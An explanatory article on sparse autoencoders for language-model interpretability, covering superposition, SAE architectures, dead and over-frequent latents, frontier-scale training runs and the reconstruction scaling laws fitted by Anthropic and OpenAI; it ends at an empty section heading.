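# Sparse autoencoder scaling laws and the 2025 reassessment of the method

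## What is a sparse autoencoder, and why make it large?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. It takes a long list of numbers that is hard to interpret and represents it with a few active units out of a very large set. Researchers hope that each unit stands for one concept, such as French text or the Golden Gate Bridge. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which studies how a trained network computes its outputs. In 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI, the makers of Claude and GPT-4, trained SAEs with millions of units on production language models and reported that reconstruction error fell predictably as the SAEs grew. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team deprioritised basic research on SAEs after they performed worse than simpler methods on a practical task.

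### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a vector for each token through its layers. In a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, this vector is called the residual stream. Each layer takes its input from the residual stream and adds its output back to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the vector's length as hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. A model's activations are the values at one point in the network for one token. The subject model is the language model whose activations a sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes as input.

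Reading the numbers one at a time reveals little, because a single coordinate of the residual stream has no special status. One could rotate the whole stream, and rotate every matrix that touches it to match, without changing the model's behaviour. The neurons inside a transformer's MLP layers (the blocks that alternate with its attention layers) are different, because a nonlinear function acts on each of them separately. But these neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

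The linear representation hypothesis holds that a network represents each concept, or feature, as a direction in activation space, and that the activation vector is a sum of these directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) cites the best-known evidence, which is that subtracting the word vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". The network may use any amount of nonlinear computation to work out whether a passage is in French, for example, as long as it represents the result linearly.

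A space with d dimensions has room for at most d mutually perpendicular directions. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more than d features by using directions that are almost perpendicular, and the number of those grows exponentially with d. This causes interference, since one active feature looks like several others being slightly active. The interference is low if features are sparse, meaning that few are present at once.

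Elhage and colleagues showed this in a toy network trained to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon with neighbouring directions 72 degrees apart. In that arrangement, a feature at strength 1 adds about 0.31 to each neighbour, which a nonlinear filter can remove. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) revisits the same toy model with all features equally important and describes an intermediate regime in which the directions overlap but the network still leaves some features out.

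Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how far any of this carries over to real language models. SAEs don't strictly depend on it, because a sparse and readable breakdown of the activations could be useful even if part of the model's computation is nonlinear and the breakdown misses it.

Bricken and colleagues also tried to train models without superposition, but gave up. They explain why with a short calculation. Suppose a single on-off neuron has to serve four mutually exclusive features, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours a neuron that responds to several features, even without superposition. The remaining option was to decompose the activations after training.

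### Encoder, decoder and loss

Given an activation vector x with d numbers, the encoder of an SAE computes the strengths of n units, its latents:

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

E is a matrix with n rows, b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU turns every negative number into zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

x̂ = Dz + b

Each column of D is a direction in activation space, so the reconstruction has the same form that the linear representation hypothesis proposes for the activation itself. Anthropic's papers call a latent a "feature", but the terms are worth distinguishing because a feature is a property that the subject model is thought to represent, and an SAE may not have a latent for it.

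The original training loss has two terms:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

The squared error term penalizes inaccurate reconstruction. The other term, the L1 penalty, increases with feature activity, and the researcher chooses its weight, λ. The SAE is trained on model activations without any concept labels. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion activations.

Suppose an SAE with four latents and zero offsets receives an activation of three numbers, x = (0.8, 1.9, 1.0). Each latent uses one direction of length 1 both to detect and to rebuild. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) applied SAEs that share directions in this way to real models.

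| Latent | Direction | Match with x | Strength after ReLU | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−1, 0, 0) | −0.8 | 0 | none |
| 2 | (0, −1, 0) | −1.9 | 0 | none |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 1.0 | 1.0 | (0, 0, 1.0) |
| 4 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 2.0 | 2.0 | (1.2, 1.6, 0) |

Latents 3 and 4 fire, and the reconstruction is (1.2, 1.6, 1.0). It misses x by (−0.4, 0.3, 0), a squared error of 0.25. If latent 3 stood for French and latent 4 for legal language, the SAE would have described three opaque numbers as "French at strength 1, legal language at strength 2", plus an unexplained remainder. Adding latent 1 would remove the remainder, because 0.625 of latent 1, 1 of latent 3 and 2.375 of latent 4 add up to x exactly. But the description would then need three latents when two were nearly enough.

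Because of that trade-off, researchers use several numbers to report an SAE's quality. The dictionary width, n, is the total number of latents, here 4. L0 is the number of latents active on a token, usually averaged over many tokens; here it is 2. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) defines normalised MSE as the mean squared error divided by the error of always predicting the mean activation, so it is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for one no better than predicting the mean. If the mean in the example is zero, that baseline has an error of 0.64 + 3.61 + 1 = 5.25, and the normalised MSE is 0.25/5.25, or about 0.048.

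A low error at a low L0 doesn't guarantee an interesting SAE. Gao and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an SAE with unlimited width and a single active latent per token could have one latent for every possible activation, so that it would reconstruct perfectly but reveal no structure.

### Three ways to keep the latents few

The aim is to keep L0 low, but L0 is a count that jumps between whole numbers, and gradient descent (the small-step procedure that trains neural networks) can't optimize a quantity that jumps. The L1 penalty is a smooth substitute, but it can reward lower strengths even when they make the reconstruction worse. In the example, with λ set to 1, strengths of 1 and 2 give a loss of 0.25 + 3 = 3.25. Lowering both strengths by 0.5 raises the squared error to 0.75 but reduces the penalty to 2, so the loss falls to 2.75.

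*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) attributes this effect, called shrinkage, to penalising both of the encoder's jobs. The encoder detects which latents should be active and estimates their strengths, and the penalty is needed for detection but only biases the estimates. The Gated SAE separates the two jobs and penalises only detection. On subject models of up to 7 billion parameters, it needed about half as many active latents for a comparable reconstruction.

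An autoencoder could also cut the L1 penalty tenfold, without changing its reconstruction, by dividing every strength by ten and multiplying the decoder's columns by ten. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by fixing each column's length at 1. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) instead multiply each strength in the penalty by the length of its column, which has the same effect.

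TopK drops the penalty and trains on reconstruction error alone. The encoder keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher chooses L0 directly. To check for shrinkage, Gao and colleagues froze the decoder and the set of active latents, then searched for better strengths for those latents. The improved strengths were higher on average in ReLU SAEs, as one would expect if the penalty had been pushing them down, but not in TopK SAEs. The correction closed only part of the gap between the two designs, so L1 must do some further damage, perhaps to the directions themselves. TopK also gives every token exactly k latents, however simple or complicated the token is, which Gao and colleagues think is probably suboptimal.

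JumpReLU gives each latent a threshold θ, outputting zero below it and the unchanged value above it. This removes small false activations without shrinking the real ones. A latent's raw value may sit just above zero when its feature is absent, and a ReLU would output that value as an activation. Lowering the offset c would bring it to zero, but would also subtract the same amount from every real activation, which is shrinkage again.

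The threshold θ is hard to train because a tiny change in it almost never changes the loss on a given token. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) penalise L0 itself and get a usable gradient from the activations within a narrow window around the threshold. They prove that this estimates the gradient of the average loss, which varies smoothly with θ.

On Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, JumpReLU SAEs with 131,000 latents reconstructed activations more faithfully than Gated SAEs at any given L0, and at least as faithfully as TopK SAEs. People and automated raters found randomly chosen latents from the three designs about equally interpretable. The choice of activation function seems to affect reconstruction error at a given sparsity a good deal, but interpretability much less.

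### From sparse coding to language models

The idea behind sparse autoencoders is older than language models. In 1993 Mallat and Zhang described signals as sparse combinations of elements from an over-complete dictionary, which has more elements than the signal has dimensions. In 1996 Olshausen and Field proposed learning the dictionary from the data, and the approach became influential in image processing. Early sparse autoencoders worked directly on images, and their latents picked out things like edges, according to *Position* (2025), a paper on using SAEs to discover unknown concepts. Makhzani and Frey introduced the TopK version in 2013. Sharkey and others later applied SAEs to a small transformer in interim reports that responded to the toy models of superposition.

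Finding the sparse combination behind a given vector is hard, and exact methods don't scale. Bricken and colleagues also preferred the cruder SAE because a very powerful algorithm might find features that the subject model cannot access, whereas an SAE's encoder is about as simple as one of the model's own layers.

Two papers in the autumn of 2023 made the case for using sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on language models. Cunningham and colleagues worked mainly on the residual streams of two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, which have 512 and 1,024 dimensions respectively. To score a latent, they had one language model write a description of it from sample texts and then use that description to predict where the latent would fire. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. On average, SAE latents scored much higher than single coordinates, random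 directions or the output of classical methods such as principal component analysis. This advantage shrank in later layers and had almost disappeared by the last one. The scores also weren't high in absolute terms. The first five latents in one dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19.

Bricken and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of the 512 MLP neurons in a one-layer transformer, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. They examined a few latents closely, and acknowledge choosing ones that were easy to analyse. One fires on Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. The neuron that most closely matches it responds to a mix of non-English languages. When they ran the method on a second transformer trained from a different random start,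 they found a near-copy of the Arabic latent, with a correlation of 0.91. Across the whole dictionary, the median correlation with the closest match was 0.72, against 0.46 for neurons. This is decent evidence that the latents are more than an accident of one training run, though both transformers learned from the same data.

### Why size

A frontier language model can write about an enormous number of people, places, laws and software libraries. If each has its own direction, and one latent can stand for only one of them, a dictionary of a few thousand latents has to merge or miss most of these concepts. Gao and colleagues hypothesize that faithfully representing the state of a model like GPT-4 will take a large number of sparse features because its capabilities are so broad. Superposition allows a residual stream with thousands of dimensions to hold more features than it has dimensions.

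Even Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model provided some support for this. Only their wider dictionaries contained a chain of latents that together reproduced a memorised stock phrase from software licences. But the argument doesn't specify how many latents are enough. A falling error also doesn't show whether the new latents match anything in the subject model, because a wider dictionary can lower the error just by cutting the activations into finer pieces.

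In 2023 it was also unclear whether the method would work on a large model. Anthropic's post *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model* (2024) describes both an engineering problem and a scientific one. The engineering problem was the amount of parallel computation required. The scientific problem was that large models behave differently from small ones, so a technique that worked on a one-layer transformer might fail on Claude. Anthropic and OpenAI tested the method on large models in 2024. Anthropic trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, and OpenAI trained one with 16 million on GPT-4.

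## How were sparse autoencoders trained on frontier models, and how many latents were dead?

Anthropic published its runs first, on 21 May 2024. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, the mid-sized model in the Claude 3 family, using the version then in production. They chose the residual stream partly because it has fewer dimensions than an MLP layer, so the SAE needs less compute, and the middle of the network because they expected to find abstract features there. The SAEs had 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 latents (1M, 4M and 34M from here on), and all three used a ReLU encoder and an L1 penalty. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations (a normalised MSE of 0.35 or less).

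In June, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI reported training a TopK SAE with 16 million latents on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations. They chose a layer five-sixths of the way through the network because they expected it to contain many features without being specialised for predicting the next token. They used a context length of only 64 tokens, which they acknowledge may be too short to bring out GPT-4's most interesting behaviour. They also lacked the compute to train this SAE to convergence.

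An SAE this wide is itself a large model. The encoder and the decoder each have one weight for every pairing of a latent with a dimension, so if GPT-4's residual stream had 10,000 dimensions (OpenAI hasn't published the number), 16 million latents would need 320 billion weights. Gao and colleagues split the SAE 512 ways across processors and wrote code that takes advantage of sparsity. Once the encoder has selected the k active latents, the decoder and most of the gradient calculation can skip the others. The encoder must still compute every latent's value to find the k largest, which limits the theoretical saving to a factor of about six.

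### DeepMind's open suites

Google DeepMind trained SAEs on many parts of a model instead of training one enormous dictionary. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released JumpReLU SAEs for every layer and sub-layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and for selected layers of the 27B model. They did so because the cost of training a full set had kept researchers outside industry from doing this work. Training the suite of more than 400 SAEs took over a fifth of GPT-3's training compute, and DeepMind stored roughly 20 pebibytes of activations.

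The successor, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), describes SAEs for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Each layer has SAEs at three places (the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream after the MLP), with about 16,000 or 256,000 latents. Four layers of each model also have residual-stream SAEs with about a million latents. Every SAE has a second version fine-tuned on chat data. The suite also includes transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict an MLP layer's output from its input, and some models that span several layers.

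Google DeepMind (2025) announced the suite that December as a tool for studying jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) and gaps between a model's stated reasoning and its internal state. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the interpretability team says it has deprioritised fundamental research on SAEs, so the release was more a service to other researchers than a change of mind. The only figures on the suite's scale are second-hand, from Endigest, an automated summary of the announcement. It gives about 110 petabytes of stored data and over a trillion parameters in total, and describes the suite as the largest open-source interpretability toolkit up to then. If the storage figure is right, the suite takes up about five times as much storage as the first Gemma Scope.

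The dictionaries didn't grow to match. The widest SAE in Gemma Scope 2 has about 1/32 as many latents as Anthropic's largest SAE from the year before.

### The Golden Gate Bridge latent

The main news in 2024 was that the method worked on a large model. Claude 3 Opus scored 100 random latents from the Sonnet SAEs and 100 random neurons, using the same kind of explain-and-predict test as Cunningham and colleagues, and the latents were significantly more interpretable on average. Many latents responded to the same concept in several languages, and some also responded to it in images, although Templeton and colleagues had trained the SAEs only on text.

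The best-known example from Templeton and colleagues is a latent in the 34M SAE that fires on the Golden Gate Bridge. Almost all of its strongest activations are on references to the bridge. It also fires strongly on the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article about the bridge in languages including Chinese, Russian and Greek. When they clamped the latent at ten times its highest observed value, the model began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

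Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 activations of the Golden Gate Bridge latent from 0 (the description is irrelevant to the text) to 3 (it cleanly identifies the text). Strong activations scored high, but the scores fell as the activations weakened, and some of the weak ones were on text about other San Francisco landmarks, or similar bridges or monuments elsewhere. A contemporary critic objected that the median text on which the latent fires would score 0 on Anthropic's own scale. The name therefore describes the latent's strongest activations and would mislead anyone who applied it to a typical one.

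This seems right about the name. Someone who looks up the active latents for an ordinary sentence will mostly see weak activations, and labels based on the strongest examples may have little to do with that sentence. Templeton and colleagues give the usual defence, that large activations have the most influence on the model's behaviour. They add that rounding small activations down to zero can make a latent more specific without much loss in reconstruction. They also list several possible causes of the weak activations, including interference between features and the model using activation strength to express confidence, but they don't settle on one. The steering experiment doesn't show how the model uses the latent at low strengths, because it set the latent to ten times its maximum.

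The evidence is stronger for a code-error latent in the 1M SAE. It fires on a misspelt variable name in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence, and it also fires on division by zero. Clamping it to a high value made the model invent an error message for correct code, while clamping it to a large negative value made the model predict the output that buggy code would have produced without the bug. These effects in both directions are decent evidence that the latent is tied to how the model handles errors, whatever its weakest activations mean.

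Gao and colleagues at OpenAI found GPT-4 latents for complicated ideas, such as rings in algebra, but judged that a large fraction of randomly chosen activations, especially in GPT-4, were not yet adequately monosemantic.

### Counting the live latents

A more basic problem was that many latents never fired. Templeton and colleagues called a latent dead if it stayed inactive over a sample of 10 million tokens, and Gao and colleagues adopted the same threshold. Turning the published percentages into counts changes the picture of which SAE was the largest:

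| SAE | Total latents | Share dead | Live latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet, 1M | 1.05 million | about 2% | about 1.03 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, 4M | 4.19 million | about 35% | about 2.7 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, 34M | 33.55 million | about 65% | about 12 million |
| GPT-4, 16M | 16 million | 7% | about 15 million |

Anthropic's 34M SAE had 29 million more latents than its 4M SAE, but only about 9 million more live ones. OpenAI's SAE was half as wide as Anthropic's largest and had more live latents, though the subject models, layers and activation functions all differed.

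Dead latents also waste computation, because the encoder computes a value for every latent on every token. With 65% dead, about two-thirds of that computation produces nothing. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures, which made reconstruction substantially worse. The 90% figure comes from an SAE with 2 million latents on GPT-2 small, an early and much smaller OpenAI model, so it isn't directly comparable with the 7% for GPT-4.

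### Why latents die

A latent learns from the reconstruction loss only on tokens where it fires. ReLU outputs zero for all negative inputs, so the latent's weights get no gradient on other tokens. The same is true of any latent outside the top k in a TopK SAE. A latent that has stopped firing on every token therefore gets no more updates from this loss. It can recover only if something else changes, such as a shared offset or the values of competing latents.

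Width makes this worse because only a fixed number of latents can fire on each token. In the GPT-2 experiment, 32 of 2 million latents could fire per token, so the average latent fired about once in 65,000 tokens, or about twice per training step at OpenAI's usual batch size of 131,072 tokens. A latent that fires somewhat less often than average may not fire for many steps, while other latents get better at representing the activations it might have learned to represent. The learning rate seems to matter too. Gao and colleagues noticed that lower rates left fewer latents dead, though they did not test this systematically.

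### Four remedies

Resampling, the crudest remedy, gives dead latents new weights at a few points during training. In 2023 Bricken and colleagues aimed each replacement at an activation that the SAE was reconstructing badly, so that the latent would be useful immediately. However, dead latents stay idle until the next resampling, and their replacements have less time to train. Gao and colleagues resampled four times per run for their ReLU, Gated and other baselines on GPT-2 small, and generally ended with few dead latents.

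Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind also used resampling when fine-tuning the Gemma Scope SAEs on chat data, as they describe in research notes from March 2025. They randomly re-initialised some latents before fine-tuning because they suspected that the existing ones were already occupied and couldn't adapt. This made no significant difference to how well the SAE worked for detecting harmful requests, and it seemed to lower the automated interpretability scores, possibly because the replacement latents had trained only for the short fine-tuning run.

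In January 2024, Jermyn and Templeton at Anthropic proposed ghost gradients, which train dead latents continuously. An additional loss term treats the dead latents as active and trains them to predict what the live latents fail to reconstruct. ReLU has zero gradient for negative inputs, so the method instead passes the dead latents' pre-activations through an exponential function, whose gradient is never zero.

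The auxiliary loss of Gao and colleagues is a close relative designed for TopK. Let e = x − x̂ be the part of the activation that the SAE has missed. Among the latents that haven't fired for 10 million tokens, the method picks the ones with the largest values, typically 512 of them, and uses only these to build an estimate ê of the error. The training loss then becomes

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖e − ê‖²

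with α typically 1/32. Dead latents now compete only with one another, so some of them receive a gradient on every token and move towards directions that would reduce the error. Once a latent is useful enough to reach the ordinary top k, it counts as live again. The extra term adds only about 10% to the computing cost, since the encoder has already calculated the values that it needs.

The remaining remedy for dead latents is to initialize the encoder to the transpose of the decoder. Each latent's encoder and decoder directions then start out the same but can diverge during training. This adds no compute during training because it only changes the initialization.

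A short calculation shows why this helps. Suppose that a single latent fires at strength s and has a decoder direction d of length 1. The squared error changes from ‖x‖² to

‖x − sd‖² = ‖x‖² − 2s(x·d) + s²

If the encoder direction is random and independent of d, then x·d is negative about as often as it is positive. The middle term therefore averages to zero, and firing increases the error by s² on average. Gradient descent can reduce that error by making the latent fire less, which moves it closer to being dead. If the encoder direction equals d, then s = x·d and firing reduces the error by s², so the latent is useful from the first training step. The calculation is more complicated when many latents are active at once, but the same tendency should remain.

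Gao and colleagues attribute most of their improvement to the combination of the auxiliary loss and the transposed initialisation. When they used either or both, the number of dead latents spiked early in training and then generally declined.

Initialising the encoder as the transpose of the decoder is probably not enough alone to prevent dead latents at the largest widths. Templeton and colleagues cite Anthropic's April 2024 training update for their method, and that update includes this initialisation, yet 65% of the latents in their 34M SAE were dead. Their SAEs lacked OpenAI's auxiliary loss, but they also differed in other ways, including the L1 penalty, so this comparison can't show that the missing loss caused the dead latents. McDougall and colleagues also initialised the Gemma Scope 2 encoders as transposes of the decoders.

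### Dead or only rare?

Some latents should fire rarely, because some concepts are rare. If a latent fires independently on a fraction p of tokens, the chance that it stays silent over 10 million tokens is about e^(−10,000,000p):

| How often the latent fires | Expected activations in 10 million tokens | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million tokens | 10 | 0.005% |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 | 37% |
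| 1 in 100 million | 0.1 | 90% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.01 | 99% |

The window works well for latents that fire more than about once in a million tokens and fails for those that fire less than once in 10 million. This calculation understates the chance of missing a latent in real text, because mentions of an obscure subject come in clusters. A latent that fires ten times in one document and then not for 10 million tokens has the same average rate as one in the top row, but the chance of missing it is closer to the 37% in the second row.

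This matters for the widest dictionaries. Templeton and colleagues compared how often various words appeared in the training data with whether an SAE had a matching latent. They found that an SAE became more likely than not to have a latent for a concept at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. For the 34M SAE, that is roughly one in 12 million tokens, which is about where the window stops being reliable for identifying dead latents. A latent for such a concept would probably fire more often than the word appears, because it would also fire on related text. Even so, some of the 22 million latents counted as dead in that SAE may have been live but rarely active. Repeating the count on a billion tokens would help, because a latent that fires once in 100 million tokens would then fire ten times on average.

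Rarity is unlikely to explain most of the dead latents, though. On GPT-2 small, measured over the same 10-million-token window, up to 90% of latents were dead without countermeasures and almost none were dead with the auxiliary loss. The activations evidently contained plenty for those latents to represent, but ordinary training had failed to make the latents learn it.

The window also affects training, because the auxiliary loss applies to latents that have not fired within it. Over OpenAI's 40 billion tokens, a latent that fires once in 100 million tokens would have about 400 activations to learn from. But it would be flagged as dead for most of the run, and the auxiliary loss would push it towards reconstructing the SAE's current errors. Gao and colleagues note that one activation in 10 million tokens is therefore in some sense the minimum frequency for a latent, although the small weight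 on the auxiliary loss may allow lower frequencies. The auxiliary loss can thus make it harder to learn rare features, which are one reason for making the dictionary so wide.

### Latents that fire too often

Some latents have the opposite problem and fire on a large share of all tokens. Gao and colleagues looked at the most active latents in many different SAEs for GPT-2 small and kept finding the same ones. One fired on about 40% of tokens, more often towards the end of the text, and another on about 35%, more often towards the beginning. A third fired on about 30% of tokens and most strongly on the first token, but its weaker activations looked uninterpretable. They also found pairs of latents with almost exactly opposite directions. They suspect one latent in each pair cancels spurious activations of the other, which would be a failure of optimisation.

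Smith and colleagues found latents of this kind in both JumpReLU and TopK SAEs. They focused on latents that fire on more than about 10% of tokens, which often seem uninterpretable. They trace the problem to how these SAEs control sparsity. L0 is the sum of all the latents' firing frequencies, so a limit or penalty on it constrains only their average. A single latent that fires on 40% of tokens adds as much to L0 as 400,000 latents that each fire on one token in a million. If the single latent reduces reconstruction error more, training will favour it.

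Their solution adds a term to the L0 penalty that grows with the square of each latent's firing frequency. The researcher chooses a frequency scale, which sets the frequency above which the squared term is larger than the ordinary one. If the two terms are equal for a latent that fires on 10% of tokens, the total penalty is a tenth higher than under plain L0 for a latent that fires on 1% of tokens, and six times as high for one that fires on 50%. Smith and colleagues considered using the squared term alone, but it would penalise rare latents too lightly. Firing frequencies would then cluster around the average, and the SAE would lose its rarest latents as well as its most frequent ones.

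In SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, the penalty removed nearly all high-frequency latents and left the rest of the frequency distribution mostly unchanged. Reconstruction at a given L0 was slightly worse than with the standard JumpReLU penalty, but still compared well with TopK and Gated SAEs.

The new penalty's effect on interpretability depends on how the scores are averaged. When every latent counted equally, the scores showed no clear pattern. Smith and colleagues prefer to weight each latent by how often it fires, because someone inspecting the active latents on a random token will see the frequent ones far more often. With that weighting, the new penalty tended to score better than the standard one, although Gated SAEs scored best when few latents were active.

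They were unsure whether this is an improvement, because the penalty may simply split one uninterpretable latent into several less frequent ones that are just as hard to interpret. Some high-frequency latents may also represent something real that nobody has identified yet. The GPT-2 latents that track position in the text support this second possibility, because every token has a position, so a latent that represents it should fire often. McDougall and colleagues at DeepMind still trained the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs with a secondary penalty on high-frequency latents, alongside a penalty that steers L0 towards a chosen target.

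### How far the problem is solved

Dead latents look mostly solved as an engineering problem. OpenAI's SAE reached 16 million latents with 7% dead, for about 10% more computation, and the remedies are simple enough for others to copy. SAEs without TopK can also have few dead latents. In their GPT-4 experiments, Gao and colleagues replaced resampling in the baseline SAEs with a gradual increase of the L1 penalty over the first 5% of training, and these baselines generally had no more dead latents than the TopK SAEs. The best evidence still comes from one company's experiments, and a 34-million-latent SAE with the full set of remedies might turn out differently.

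However, a live latent isn't necessarily meaningful. The auxiliary loss trains dead latents to reduce the remaining error, whether or not the subject model uses their directions to represent concepts. If part of that error has no structure, a revived latent can fit some of it and count as live without being interpretable. The number of live latents therefore measures how much of the dictionary is in use, and learning what the latents represent requires testing them individually.

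Even with these remedies, finding rare concepts takes a lot of compute. The relationship that Templeton and colleagues observed implies that a dictionary needs roughly a billion live latents to have one dedicated to a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. They also expect the amount of training data to grow in proportion to the number of latents, if each latent's feature must appear a fixed number of times in training. OpenAI used about 2,500 tokens per latent. At that ratio, a billion latents would take 2.5 trillion tokens. Compute grows with the number of latents multiplied by the number of training steps, so the run would need about 4,000 times as much compute as OpenAI's run on GPT-4.

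## What do the scaling laws say?

A run with millions of latents costs too much to repeat with many different settings. Researchers therefore train a series of smaller SAEs, fit a formula to the results and extrapolate it. They call such a formula a scaling law. It is usually a power law:

error = a·x^(−b) + e

Here x is a resource such as compute or dictionary width, and b is the exponent. Multiplying x by ten divides the first term by 10^b, so the term shrinks faster when b is larger. The constant e is the irreducible loss, or floor, which is the error that would remain at unlimited x if the formula held that far.

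Anthropic and OpenAI fitted four such laws between them. They are easy to confuse, because in all four a loss falls as SAEs grow.

| Law | What falls | What grows | Published formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | squared error plus L1 penalty | compute | none |
| OpenAI, L(C) | normalised MSE | compute | 0.09 + 0.056·C^(−0.084) |
| OpenAI, L(N) | normalised MSE at convergence | width | contained in the joint law |
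| OpenAI, L(n, k) | normalised MSE at convergence | width and active latents | six coefficients, given below |

### Anthropic: how to spend a compute budget

The earliest of the four comes from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (April 2024), informal notes that studied SAEs on the residual stream of a four-layer transformer. Templeton and colleagues then repeated the analysis on Claude 3 Sonnet. In both cases, the quantity that falls is the training loss, with a weight of 5 on the L1 penalty.

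Compute grows with both the number of latents and the number of training steps, so on a fixed budget, doubling the latents means halving the steps. An SAE with too few latents lacks capacity, while having too many leaves too few steps to train them well. The researchers swept over both numbers and recorded the combination with the lowest loss at each budget.

On Claude 3 Sonnet, the lowest achievable loss fell approximately as a power law in compute. The best width and the best number of steps also grew approximately as power laws. Width grew somewhat faster, though Templeton and colleagues warn that this may change at higher budgets. Because compute is the product of width and steps, their exponents must add up to 1, so the exponent for width, which Anthropic did not publish, must be a little above one half. If it were 0.55, the best use of a hundredfold larger budget would be about 12.6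 times as many latents and 7.9 times as many steps.

Templeton and colleagues used the analysis to choose the number of training steps for the 34M SAE, and they set the learning rates of the larger runs by extrapolating a downward trend from smaller ones. But they published no exponents and left the units off some of the plots, so nobody outside Anthropic can calculate what loss the law predicts for a given budget. The best split probably also depends on the training recipe, because it counts dead latents as well as live ones, and a recipe that kept more of them alive might favour a different width.

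A bigger difficulty is that the loss combines reconstruction error and sparsity, which a user of the SAE would want to know separately. Anthropic's notes include three SAEs of the same width (131,072 latents) on the four-layer model's residual stream. With L1 weights of 2, 5 and 10, they had normalised MSEs of 0.095, 0.163 and 0.255, and 82, 33 and 9 active latents per token. Anthropic says that losses with different weights are not comparable. Even at a single weight, sparsity can change while the loss stays almost the same. In some cases, halving the width and training for twice as long changed the squared error and the L1 term by less than 1%, but lowered the number of active latents per token by 30%. Readers therefore can't work out how many latents are active from a point on Anthropic's curve.

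### OpenAI: error against compute

TopK avoids this problem because it fixes L0 in advance. For their first law, L(C), Gao and colleagues looked for the lowest error at each compute budget, whether or not the SAE had finished learning. The version of their paper published at the ICLR conference in 2025 gives the fit for GPT-4:

L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056·C^(−0.084)

C is the SAE's training compute as a fraction of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4. The formula gives an error of about 0.31 at a ten-millionth of GPT-4's compute and about 0.24 at a hundred times that. Halving the part of the error above the floor takes 2^(1/0.084), or about 3,800, times the compute. The smallest SAEs in the series did not fit the trend.

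Gao and colleagues call this approach "arguably unprincipled" for SAEs. Researchers borrowed it from language models, where they usually want the predictions themselves and so aim for a lower loss. They train an SAE to get its latents, and reconstruction is only a means to that end. Comparing errors across widths is also unfair, because a wider SAE has a looser information bottleneck.

With 32 active latents, specifying which ones they are takes about 520 bits in a dictionary of 1 million latents and about 650 bits in one of 16 million. The wider SAE can therefore carry more information about each activation at the same L0, so its error should be lower even if its latents are no more meaningful. This objection applies to OpenAI's other two laws, since they also compare widths.

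Gao and colleagues found that L(C) also depends heavily on training details such as batch size and gradient clipping (a cap on the size of each update), but that these made little difference to the error at convergence.

### OpenAI: error against width

For L(N), they trained each SAE until its error had almost stopped improving. This gives the best reconstruction their method can reach at a given width, regardless of compute. In practice, they would choose a token budget between the two extremes.

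Wider SAEs need more tokens to converge, but fewer per latent. The number of tokens grew as about n^0.65 on GPT-4 and about n^0.6 on GPT-2 small, where n is the number of latents. At the GPT-4 rate, an SAE 16 times wider needs about 6 times as many tokens, which is 38% as many per latent. Each token also takes 16 times as much compute, so training takes about 97 times as much compute in total.

This saving can't continue indefinitely because, as Gao and colleagues point out, the number of tokens each latent learns from would eventually approach zero. Keeping the number of tokens per latent constant looks wasteful over the range OpenAI measured, but it may be safer for a dictionary of a billion latents.

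The learning rate also has to change with width. The largest rate at which training converged fell as 1/√n, so making an SAE four times as wide halved that maximum. The best rate for reaching convergence was about a quarter of the best rate for L(C).

How fast the error falls with width depends partly on the SAE's design. On GPT-2 small with 128 active latents, the error fell faster for TopK SAEs than for ReLU SAEs, so TopK's advantage in reconstruction grew with width. The scaling exponent therefore depends on both the subject model and the SAE's training method.

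### The joint law, worked through

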